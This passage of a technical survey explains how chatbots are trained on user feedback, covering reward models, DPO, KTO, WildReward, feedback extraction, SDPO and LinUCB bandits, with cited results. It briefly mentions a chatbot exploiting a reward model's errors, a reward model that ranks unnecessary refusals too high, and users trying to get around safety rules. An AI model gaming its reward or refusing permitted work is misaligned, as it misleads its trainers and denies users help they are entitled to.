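A team that only ranks replies by one signal can skip the correction, because multiplying all the odds by the same number doesn't change the order. Averaging uncorrected scores can change the order, though it didn't in Han and colleagues' test of three versions of the chatbot. The averages there were 0.022, 0.026 and 0.029, over 20 times the real rate of hearts. To estimate the rate itself, the team should correct each score before averaging, because a few very high scores can account for most of the expected hearts.

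### Pairs

When users or annotators choose between two replies to the same prompt, the usual loss comes from the formula in Christiano and colleagues' reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry formula:

loss = −log σ(score of the chosen reply − score of the rejected reply)

Here σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen reply scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Pairs are the best choice when a team can get them, because the same judge compares both replies to the same request.

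*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta relied mainly on pairs of replies compared by annotators because it found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. It also removed pairs in which the replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to reward length or emoji use.

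The team trained two kinds of model on the pairs. One scores each reply separately, and the other reads both replies and predicts which is better. The team used the first kind to train the chatbot because only that kind scores a single reply. They used both kinds to compare finished versions of the chatbot, because a chatbot that has exploited errors in one model may do less well with the other.

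People often disagree about which reply is more engaging, and this can hide a model's progress. When Nie and colleagues tested a reward model on pairs that each had one annotator's label, its accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training. On pairs where three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. A model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair did as well (71.0%). If a team can get only a few second opinions, it should probably use them for the test set.

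### Graded satisfaction

Some data falls between a yes/no reaction and a full comparison. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, built a reward model from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used a language model to judge each reply by the user's next message, on this scale:

1. Explicit rejection
2. Error correction
3. Positive engagement, such as a relevant follow-up question
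4. Explicit satisfaction

The researchers left the neutral category out of training. In a preliminary sample of 10,000 messages, 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

The researchers then relabelled neutral messages as positive if they were close to a positive message in both topic and time, which added about 12,000 positive examples. They also corrected the labels in 572 cases where a user had complained about a justified refusal. This left about 186,000 examples.

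The model learns three yes/no questions about each reply, namely whether its grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is the sum of the three cross-entropy losses, and the score is

score = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Ordinal regression uses the order of the grades without assuming equal steps between them, although this final score counts each step as one point.

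The larger WildReward model, with 8 billion parameters, did well on tests of factual accuracy and poorly on some others.

| Benchmark | WildReward | Best of eight other reward models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench (general) | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench Hard (misleading style) | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE Human (people's preferences) | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE Correctness (factual accuracy) | 65.6 | 64.4 |

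These are good results for a model trained without annotated pairs, given that some of the other models were almost nine times its size. They also suggest that users are useful judges of replies that look good but are wrong, perhaps because users discover the errors when they try to use the replies.

The number of users mattered as well as the number of ratings. Models trained on datasets of the same size did better when the ratings came from ten times as many people.

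The 572 corrected refusals made up only 0.3% of the data, but training without them cut the smaller model's accuracy at ranking a refusal above a harmful answer from 90% to 29%. It also raised the model's accuracy at ranking a helpful answer above an unnecessary refusal from 72% to 97%, so the corrections also made the model rank unnecessary refusals too high.

The third grade is debatable, because users also ask follow-up questions when a reply has left something out. Peng and colleagues checked 100 examples from the finished dataset and found few errors, but a reader of the log often can't tell whether a user asked out of interest or because the reply was incomplete.

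### Training a language model directly on ratings

A team can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model on pairs. For each reply, let

r = log(π(reply) / π_ref(reply))

where π is the probability that the model in training would write this reply to the prompt, and π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training. If r is positive, training has made the reply more likely. The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with β × r as the score:

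loss = −log σ(β × r of the chosen reply − β × r of the rejected reply)

β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy.

Most users rate one reply at a time, so DPO can't use their ratings. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed an alternative for this case, named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO gives each reply a value v:

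v = w₊ × σ(β × (r − z)) for a thumbs-up

v = w₋ × σ(β × (z − r)) for a thumbs-down

The loss is w − v, averaged over all the ratings, where w is whichever weight applies.

- **r** is the same as in DPO. If r = 20 for a reply of 200 tokens, the model has become about 10% more likely to choose each token, on average.
- **z** is the reference point, the average r of the replies the model now writes. It measures how far the model has moved in general, so a reply with a thumbs-up must gain more than that to count as an improvement. Computing z exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by matching prompts with replies to other prompts in the same batch, and uses 0 if the result is negative.
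- **β** controls how quickly the value levels off. The default is 0.1.
- **w₊ and w₋** are the weights of good and bad examples, which the paper writes as λ_D and λ_U.

With β = 0.1, z = 5 and both weights at 1, a reply with r = 20 has a loss of 0.18 if the user gave it a thumbs-up and 0.82 if they gave it a thumbs-down.

The weights compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

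(w₊ × number of good examples) / (w₋ × number of bad examples)

is between 1 and 1.5. For a log with 45 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down, the team could set w₊ to 1 and w₋ to between 2 and 3. If avoiding bad replies matters more than producing good ones, as with toxic language, a ratio below 1 may work better.

Because the value levels off, KTO gives little weight to ratings that strongly conflict with what the model has learned. A thumbs-up on a reply whose r is 60 points below z has about 1% of the influence of one at z. This is useful if the user pressed the wrong button, but it can also stop the model from learning something difficult.

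In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better, even though it treated each pair as two unrelated ratings. In one comparison on the same data, KTO scored 53.5% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 40.0% for DPO. It also did better than DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and adjusted the weights.

To imitate ratings from separate conversations, the researchers also trained a model on only one reply per prompt from a public dataset, which reduced the data by 72%. Its answers beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs. The difference is within the margin of error, but the first model did about as well with far less data. None of these tests used ratings from a live product, where users choose what to rate.

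Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for yes/no ratings, especially when one rating is much more common than the other. For pairs of replies where a user chose one, they expect DPO to work better if the choices are consistent and KTO if they are noisy or contradictory. In the worst case, DPO can make a model more likely to give the reply that only a minority preferred. KTO favours the majority by default, which isn't necessarily fair to the minority.

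### Using a reward model to change the policy

A reward model only scores replies, so the team still has to use the scores to improve the system's behaviour. It can do this in several ways, some of which need no further training.

Ranking is enough when the options already exist, as in a recommender. The system scores every item and shows the highest ones first.

Best-of-n selection does the same for generated text. The language model writes n replies, and the product shows the one the reward model scores highest. If 30% of the assistant's recipes are good and the reward model always scores good recipes above bad ones, choosing from four raises the share of good recipes shown to 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). Real reward models make mistakes, so the gain is smaller. The product also has to generate four replies for every one it shows.

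Rejection sampling makes the improvement permanent by training the language model on the winning replies. Nie and colleagues do this for each new version of Meta's characters:

1. Take a prompt from recent user traffic and choose the most suitable model to answer it.
2. Generate several replies and score them.
3. Keep the best reply if its score is above a threshold, and otherwise discard the prompt.
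4. Train the chatbot to imitate the replies that remain.

The researchers tried five user signals but used only two to choose these replies: the predicted chance that the user would continue within ten minutes and the predicted chance of a thumbs-up.

Reinforcement learning goes further by also learning from worse replies. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, over and over. The usual goal is to maximise

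average reward − β × KL

where the KL penalty is the cost of moving away from the reference model. It limits damage to things the reward model doesn't measure, such as grammar.

The algorithms differ in how much of the scoring they use. Online DPO generates several replies, then trains on the best and the worst as a pair. GRPO compares every reply with the average for the same prompt, so if four replies score 2, 3, 3 and 4, it makes the first less likely and the last more likely, and doesn't push the other two either way. Nie and colleagues compared the two algorithms in an A/B test with the same starting model and data. GRPO raised their measure of how widely people used the characters by 1.5% more than online DPO, probably because it used all the scores.

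Generating replies during training seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. DPO on replies generated in advance raised the model's average over six benchmarks only from 58.1 to 58.6. With online DPO, the average reached 62.6, compared with 60.4 when an established reward model called ArmoRM provided the scores. The online version also chose from eight replies instead of four, which may explain some of the difference. The replies in a log of old ratings were also generated in advance, which is a reason to train a reward model even when KTO could use the ratings directly.

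### Why scores from different prompts aren't comparable

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. If a model adds five points to the score of every reply about pasta, the extra points cancel out and the loss stays the same. Training therefore doesn't make a score of 3 for a pasta recipe mean the same as a 3 for tax advice. The units of the scores are also arbitrary. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found an average occupational bias of about 27 points in one reward model and 0.002 in another, mainly because their scales differ.

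Classifiers have a related problem, because they can predict many reactions from the task alone. Suppose goodbyes make up 10% of messages but get half of all hearts. A classifier that gives every goodbye a 1 and everything else a 0 has an AUROC of 0.70 but is useless for choosing between two replies to the same message. Nie and colleagues found that some of their signal models had learned to detect the task. A team should therefore also test its classifier on pairs of replies to the same prompt.

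Differences between users have a similar effect. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, warns that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not show which tasks the assistant does well, because people who do certain tasks may be harsher raters. If programmers approve of 40% of good replies and cooks approve of 90%, a classifier trained on their ratings will learn to score recipes above code. Recommenders that use star ratings often correct for each user's average, but this takes more ratings than most chatbot users give.

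Comparing replies to the same prompt removes any bonus they all share. Suppose two replies to a goodbye score 0.60 and 0.62, and two replies to a tax question score 0.10 and 0.30. Rejection sampling with a threshold of 0.5 would keep a goodbye reply and discard both tax replies, although the tax replies differ much more in quality. GRPO would train on the difference between the tax replies. Nie and colleagues encountered this problem when they looked for prompts that were difficult for their chatbot. Low scores often reflected the length of the reply or the conversation, so the team also looked for prompts whose replies had very different scores.

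Comparing replies to the same prompt removes the bonus only if it is the same for every reply. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave a reward model identical replies and changed only a demographic detail in the prompt. Scores were higher when the prompt indicated a white person rather than a Black person, by 0.33 points for replies originally written for the white version and 0.15 for those written for the Black version. Comparing replies to the same prompt would remove only the part of this difference that both sets of replies share.

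#### When the prompt's score is useful

Some decisions, such as choosing the best 30% of a log for training, require comparisons between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested reward models on this task. On one dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six models' scores but almost none of the variation in human ratings.

Subtracting the average score for each prompt, an obvious remedy, made the selection worse for all six models on another dataset, where the quality of replies did vary between prompts. Before the subtraction, the replies they selected had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The subtraction lowered these averages by 0.07 to 0.33 because it replaced good replies to some prompts with the least bad replies to others.

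Adding the average human rating for each prompt to the training worked better. The researchers trained small reward models to match this average as well as the differences between replies. The larger of these models selected replies rated about 0.12 points higher than those selected by a model trained only on the differences. The model trained only on differences was slightly better at choosing between replies to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), so it would have scored higher on a standard benchmark despite being worse for this job.

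WildReward should have an advantage here, because its grades are on a single scale. In Peng and colleagues' test, it was much better than Bradley–Terry models at separating good replies from bad ones across 948 conversations, but the test labels came from the same process as WildReward's training data. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, the replies it selected had an average rating of 3.24, about the same as those selected by ordinary reward models. Better selection may also matter less than it appears to. In a preliminary test, fine-tuning on data selected with and without the subtraction produced no detectable difference.

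### Personalised reward models

Even two replies to the same prompt may have no single correct order. Suppose 60% of users prefer a creamy pasta recipe and 40% prefer a vegan one. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all these users' ratings scores the creamy recipe 0.4 points higher, so best-of-n selection shows it to everyone, including the 40% who prefer the vegan one. More ratings would only make the estimate of that lead more precise.

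A personalised reward model also takes the user into account. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes PLUS, a method in which one model writes a short summary of each user's preferences and past conversations. The reward model takes this summary and the reply as input, and the researchers train the two models together.

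PLUS improved the reward model's accuracy by 11% to 77% over a standard Bradley–Terry model, depending on the data. If these gains are relative, a standard model that was right half the time would improve to between 56% and 89%. For new users and topics, PLUS was 25% better than the best earlier personalised method. The summaries also helped GPT-4o, which the researchers hadn't trained. Its replies written with the summaries beat its default replies 72% of the time.

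Most users give too few ratings to train a separate model for each person, but PLUS can also learn from conversations without ratings. Its summaries of users are ordinary text, so a product could let users read and correct them, for example if a summary lists someone as vegan when they were only cooking for a friend.

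## Extracting and using the feedback users write in conversation

A written complaint often shows how a reply failed, which is more useful than a thumbs-down that shows only that it failed. For example, "You didn't say how long to boil the pasta" shows a team what to fix. But users type such comments during ordinary conversation, so the team has to find them, decide whether they apply to other users, and turn them into something a model can learn from.

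### Finding the feedback

Liu and colleagues sort every user message after the first into one of six categories, five of which come from earlier work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. The examples below are invented.

| Category | Example, after a pasta recipe |
| --- | --- |
| Praise | "Perfect, I'm making this tonight" |
| Rephrasing | "I wanted a pasta recipe that only needs one pan" |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That amount of salt can't be right" |
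| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "It should be a teaspoon of salt, not a cup" |
| Asking for clarification | "How long do I boil the pasta?" |
| No feedback | "What should I make for dessert?" |

Corrections are more useful than bare complaints. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues deliberately broke replies, comments that explained the fix raised the share repaired by 9 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. Comments that only named the problem raised it by 6 to 17 points, and comments like "Wrong" raised it by 3 to 10.

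The clarification category is defined less consistently. Liu and colleagues define it as asking for information that the reply left out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues described it to their classifier as expressing doubt, as in "Are you sure?" In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), a framework for evaluating simulated users, it means that the user didn't understand the reply. A team that combines datasets should therefore compare category definitions as well as names.

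The definition of feedback also affects how common it appears to be. WildReward's classifier found feedback in 18% of a sample of follow-up messages from WildChat. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify messages from the same collection, and its figures work out at about 38% of follow-ups. It counted any refinement of the original request as feedback. In one example, a user asked what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asked how that world's different social classes see it. The second question could equally be a new one from a satisfied user.

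People can apply the six categories fairly consistently. Two members of Liu's team independently labelled 54 conversations, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.60 for the six categories and 0.74 for praise, complaint or neither. The team then tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. On short excerpts selected because they contained feedback, it found 69% of the feedback and produced no false positives. On fully annotated conversations, it found only 36%, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

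Out of every 100 messages in the full conversations, about 67 contained feedback. The model found 24 of these, missed 43 and flagged 15 others by mistake. It classified 42 messages correctly, whereas flagging every message would have been correct for about 67. These figures need some caution because the paper also reports 55% accuracy on the harder task of separating praise, complaints and neutral messages. A correct answer on that task also identifies whether the message contains feedback, so with only 42% accuracy on the easier task, the two tests can't have counted the same messages in the same way.

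Newer models probably do better, but a team should still test its classifier on whole conversations that people have labelled. Excerpts chosen because they contain feedback make the task look much easier than it is.

### Personal wishes and general faults

Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one with cream and bacon, and then asks for a vegan one instead. If a team trains the model to answer the first message with the vegan recipe, the model learns to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. The vegan recipe was right because of the user's second message, which other people won't have sent. But if a user corrects a cup of salt to a teaspoon, the correction improves the recipe for everyone.

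Users' wishes often conflict. Jin and colleagues examined the histories of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 36% seemed to prefer concise replies and 50% expansive ones, while 24% wanted explanations for beginners and 60% wanted expert knowledge. Training on every request to "make it shorter" would please the users who prefer concise replies but disappoint the larger group who prefer expansive ones.

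Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered complaints with a model that kept 47.9% of them. They instructed the model to classify factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing essentials as general. Requests for a different tone or length counted as personal, as did anything specific to the user's situation.

A human reviewer agreed with 86% of 165 sampled verdicts, disagreed with 7%, and lacked the expertise to judge the rest. The reviewer could see the model's verdict and reasoning, which may have made agreement more likely. A stricter test would be to ask people to classify the complaints before showing them the model's answer.

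A product can store personal comments as preferences for the users who made them. Counting them across users is also useful. If most people who ask for a weeknight pasta then say they have only 20 minutes, a quick recipe is probably a better default, even though each comment looks personal by itself.

### Training on rewritten replies

The most direct way to use a complaint is to rewrite the failed reply and train a model on the result. Liu and colleagues tested this with complaints only, because praise in their logs often followed toxic requests or attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Complaints seemed safer to use because most were about poor answers, not refusals. Fewer than 3% of replies were refusals, and replies that drew complaints were about as likely to be refusals as other replies.

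The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the user's request, the failed reply and the complaint, and asked for a better reply. They then trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, to produce the new reply from the original request. For comparison, they trained the models on replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the old reply or the complaint. The table shows the results with 20,000 conversations from WildChat.

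| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised replies, using KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| Fresh replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Fresh replies to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Replies rewritten using the complaints | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

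Training on rewritten replies gave the best results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. On WildBench, whose requests are more complex and more than five times as long, it gave worse results than training on fresh replies and left Vicuna worse than it was before training.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models trained this way learn to guess at wishes the user hasn't stated. This may help when a request is vague but can hurt when the user has already specified everything. The vegan recipe illustrates the risk, and this experiment had no filter for personal wishes.

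#### Adding the user's history

Jin and colleagues include the user's preferences in the training data, so that the model can learn who wants a vegan recipe. Their method is called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, or RLHI, and one version of it works as follows:

1. Find messages in which a user tries the same request again with feedback.
2. Ask the model to revise its reply using the message, while keeping to safety rules whatever the user suggests.
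3. Discard the revision if a reward model scores it below the original, or if the pair fails other quality checks.
4. Summarise the user's past messages in up to five points about how they like the assistant to respond.
5. Train with DPO, treating the revision as the chosen reply and the original as the rejected one, with the summary in the prompt.

The other version can use requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 replies, and a reward model scores them given the user's summary. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a pair for online DPO.

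An AI judge compared replies from Llama 3.1 8B with ChatGPT's original replies in conversations held out from training. The judge also saw a summary of the user's preferences. Llama won 32.5% of comparisons before training and 54.9% after training with revisions and user summaries. Ten people also compared the trained models with the original Llama. They preferred the model trained on revisions 73% of the time and the one trained on scored replies 74% of the time.

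Much of this improvement didn't depend on what users wrote in their complaints. A model trained the same way, but on replies regenerated without the old reply or the feedback, had a 47.3% win rate. The feedback therefore accounts for about 8 points of the 22-point gain. On AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark with no information about the user, the two models scored almost the same (35.2% and 34.7%).

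The quality checks were also essential, because training on revisions gained 23.4 points with them and only 2.5 without them in the test on real users' requests. Unfiltered revisions may have helped so little partly because the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's replies in the logs with replies from Llama. The users were complaining about ChatGPT, so some complaints may have described faults that Llama's replies didn't have. A company that trains on complaints about its own model would avoid this mismatch.

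### Learning directly from the next message

Rewriting a reply can change parts that the user never complained about. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this by keeping the original reply and adjusting the probability of each token in it. Their method, SDPO, runs the same model twice, once as normal and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. The training signal for each token is

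A = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

Suppose the assistant begins a recipe with "What a wonderful choice!" and the user replies "Just the ingredients, please". If the probability of "What" falls from 0.30 to 0.03 once the model has seen this reply, A is −2.3, and training makes that opening less likely. If the probability of "spaghetti" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, A is 0.18, and training makes that word slightly more likely.

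This method requires no classifier, rewritten reply or reward model. An unrelated message, such as an arithmetic problem, hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns little from it. In the researchers' tests, training on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for their feedback raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the score rose from 83.9 to 85.0. Training on randomly selected conversations raised the scores to 50.7 on AlpacaEval and 84.5 on IFEval, but lowered the score for maths and coding from 14.0 to 13.4.

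However, SDPO doesn't distinguish personal feedback from general feedback. Training on "I meant something vegan" would make cream and bacon less likely in the next person's recipe too. This is an advantage when each user has their own version of the model. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked concise, casual replies, a small model trained this way beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't by itself tell benign feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

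### A different update for each kind of comment

One message can contain several requests that call for different treatment. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) splits messages into separate points and labels each one. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe in under 100 words and gets 180 might reply, "That's too long, numbered steps would be nice, and what's the capital of Peru?"

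| Point | Label | Effect on training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep it under 100 words | Fix: every correct answer must do this | Changes the model's default behaviour |
| Number the steps | Spec: compatible with the request but optional | Teaches a second component when to suggest it |
| Name the capital of Peru | Null: no reliable lesson about the recipe | None |

The labels depend on the original request. If this user had asked for numbered steps at the start, numbering them would be a Fix. Under the labelling instructions, a later demand for something isn't evidence that the original request required it.

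The method, a form of selective self-learning called SLIFT, trains two small sets of extra weights on the same underlying model. One set, the Generalist, trains on only the Fixes, using a version of SDPO with an added penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. The other set, the Specialist, then learns to read a request and the Generalist's reply, and either approve the reply or suggest optional improvements. When a user sends a new request, the Generalist answers, the Specialist checks the answer, and the Generalist revises it once if the Specialist suggested a change.

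Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 15,000 examples from the WildReward data. Only 19% of the points in the feedback were Fixes, 43% were optional, and 38% had no reliable lesson. The table shows scores before and after training, including for other methods trained on the same examples.

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
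| DPO on rewritten replies | 82.0 | 43.8 | 61.9 |
| SDPO on whole messages | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| Generalist learns both Fixes and optional points | 82.9 | 44.6 | 62.2 |
| Generalist learns only Fixes | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 |
| Full method | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |

Adding the optional points to the Generalist's training removed most of the benefit of learning the Fixes, which supports keeping personal wishes out of a model's default behaviour. But with a second model, Ministral, a Generalist trained on both kinds of point did slightly better than one trained only on Fixes. The full method was best for both models.

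The SDPO result contradicts the gains that Kleine Buening and colleagues reported with the same Qwen model. Li and colleagues used different conversations and trained a small set of extra weights, which may explain the difference. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. A team choosing between the two methods should run both on its own logs.

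The labels are imperfect too. An AI judge agreed with 83% to 85% of the labels on real feedback, depending on the label, and nobody has established how often people would agree. Real feedback is also much harder to use than simulated feedback. In another AI check, 50% of real users' first follow-up messages were relevant, identified a problem, and were specific enough to act on, compared with 97% of simulated ones.

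Results from simulated users, including SDPO's personalisation test and one of RLHI's experiments, therefore probably overstate what a product would gain. In the RLHI experiment, training on simulated complaints about maths solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the simulated users always pointed to the first incorrect step, which real users often can't do.

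### The dispute over whether feedback helps

Liu and colleagues concluded that user feedback is a noisy training signal. Their training results were mixed, and they also used a reward model to compare the rewritten replies with fresh ones. On conversations from LMSYS, a site where people test chatbots, the rewritten reply won 19% of the time when the reward model was given only the original request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint. On WildChat, the figures were 9% and 44%.

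Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback is useful but automatic judges fail to detect the improvement. Their models resolved more real complaints with the user's comment than without it (89% versus 70% for the large model). Yet the judge preferred revisions made without the comment, by 55% to 33% for the large model and 52% to 35% for the small one. When only the large model's revision with feedback fixed the problem, the judge still chose it only 34% of the time.

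They argue that a model that can't find a fault without help will also struggle to recognise when someone else has fixed it. Their evidence comes from the replies they broke on purpose. When the large model acted as judge, it picked the repaired reply 88% of the time for faults it could fix unaided and 72% of the time for faults it needed feedback to fix.

Style may also bias judges. The main judge preferred the intact reply to the broken one at least 96% of the time when the two were otherwise identical. But when it compared two revisions by the large model, only one of which had repaired the fault, it chose the repaired one just 55% of the time. Feedback increased the models' content improvements relative to their style improvements, and the researchers conclude that the judge is biased towards style.

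#### How strong is the reply?

On real conversations, a revision counts as successful if it addresses the user's comment, but only one of the two revisions was written with access to that comment. The rise from 70% to 89% therefore shows that models can act on comments, which is useful to the person who complained, but not that the revised reply is better for other people. The judge that compared the two revisions wasn't shown the comment, so it may sometimes have been right that the revision written without the comment answered the original request better. The filter for general complaints reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

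Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the measure's low kappa of 0.24 against human checkers on real conversations doesn't necessarily mean frequent disagreement. A kappa of 0.24 would mean 62% agreement if the checker and the model each marked half the revisions as successful, and 85% agreement if each marked 89% as successful.

Either way, the measure's mistakes affect the 34% figure, because the researchers used the same measure to select the cases that the judge should have got right. Even a perfect judge would score 34% if only 34% of those cases were labeled correctly. The share of correct labels is probably higher, but the experiment can't show how many of the apparent errors were the judge's.

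The broken replies are better evidence, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each one and kappa was 0.81. They show that judges can miss real corrections, at least when the faults are planted and the questions are technical.

Poor judging doesn't fully explain Liu's results. In one set of comparisons, Liu's reward model was given the complaint, and the rewritten replies still won slightly less than half. The two teams also compared different things. Don-Yehiya's models revised the same old reply with and without the comment, while Liu's fresh replies came from a stronger model that wasn't given the old reply. A revision can inherit weaknesses from the reply it starts with. Perhaps a comment helps a model repair a bad reply, but a stronger model would still do better by starting again.

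Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to apply to training, but they tested only revisions. Li and colleagues report training results on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program instead of an AI judge to check whether a reply follows instructions such as a word limit. Qwen's score rose from 82.6 to 86.4 when the researchers separated required changes from optional ones, and fell slightly when they used DPO on rewritten replies without making that distinction. So training on feedback can improve a model on a measure that doesn't depend on an AI judge's preferences, but training on it indiscriminately can make the model worse.

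## Updating a live system from users' reactions

The methods above train a model on reactions users have already given, but a live system also chooses what to show next. If it always shows whatever has worked best so far, a rule researchers call greedy, it can get stuck on a worse option, as in the earlier example of two recipes.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which a system tries each option once and gets stuck on the worse one if it succeeds and the better one fails. With two recipes that please 60% and 50% of users, this happens 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5). The paper cites proofs that similar failures remain fairly likely even when the system starts by trying each option many times.

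A model that generalises from one option to another can get stuck too. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves this for problems with a "decoy", an option whose real results match what a mistaken model predicts. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 50% of users will like creamy recipes but predicts 30% for vegan ones when the true figure is 60%. It shows only creamy recipes, half the users like them as predicted, and the new data never reveals its mistake about vegan ones.

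The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing an option because the system is uncertain about it. Exploration usually reduces clicks at first, and ordinary A/B tests tend to miss its benefits. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using a Google short-video platform with billions of users. In an ordinary test, both groups of users choose from the same library of videos. If exploration in one group turns up a great new video, the system soon recommends it to the other group as well, and the difference between the groups disappears.

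The researchers therefore split the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users saw only the 5% of videos assigned to them. For one group, the system reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had enough positive reactions, it had to compete normally. After that point, 119% more videos in this group than in the other got over 100 positive reactions within a week, and 54% more got over 10 million within three months.

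To test whether a larger choice matters to users, the team hid a random part of the library from some of them for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This is indirect evidence for exploration, since adding videos to a huge library may have a smaller effect than removing them. But in a separate six-week test, a ranking system that explored where its predictions were uncertain increased the number of satisfied users.

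### Contextual bandits

A contextual bandit is an algorithm that learns which option to choose for which user while the system is running. The name comes from the classic problem of deciding which of several slot machines, or "bandits", to play. The algorithm uses some facts about the user to choose an option, records the reaction to that option only, and updates its estimates.

The simplest way to explore is called ε-greedy. The system picks an option at random for a small share ε of visits and the best-looking one for the rest. This wastes visits on options that it already knows are bad. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, proposed LinUCB, which directs exploration towards options it knows little about. For each news article, it keeps a matrix A, which records what kinds of users have seen the article, and a list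 b, which records what kinds have clicked it. On each visit, it does the following:

1. Describe the user as a list of numbers, x.
2. For each article, estimate the chance of a click as x·θ, where θ = A⁻¹b.
3. Add a bonus for uncertainty, α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), where α controls how much the system explores.
4. Show the article with the highest total.
5. Set r to 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. For the article on display, add xxᵀ to A and r × x to b.

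For a new article, A starts as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and b as zeros.

The formulas are simpler if the system has no data about its users, so x is always 1. After n showings, the estimate is clicks ÷ (n + 1), and the bonus is α ÷ √(n + 1). The table shows two recipes with α set to 1.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Times shown | 99 | 9 |
| Clicks | 50 | 4 |
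| Estimate | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Bonus | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.72 |

A greedy system would show A, but LinUCB shows B. If users keep responding poorly to B, its estimate stays low while its bonus shrinks, and LinUCB goes back to showing A.

When the system uses facts about users, the bonus also depends on who is visiting. Suppose x records only whether someone is vegan, and the system has shown a recipe to 99 meat-eaters and three vegans. The recipe's bonus is 0.10 for the next meat-eater and 0.50 for the next vegan, so the system tries the recipe on more vegans even though it has plenty of data on it overall.

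### The Yahoo news experiment

In a classic experiment, Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on logged data from the main news panel of Yahoo's front page, rather than on live users. Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to a random group of visitors in May 2009, and the researchers replayed the log of these visits. For each visit, LinUCB chose an article. If its choice matched the article the visitor had seen, the researchers counted the visit and used it to update the algorithm. Otherwise, they skipped it.

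With 20 articles to choose from, this keeps about one visit in 20. Because Yahoo had picked the articles at random, the remaining visits are a fair sample of what would have happened live, provided the visits are independent of each other. The researchers used about 4.7 million visits to tune the algorithms and 36 million from another week to compare them.

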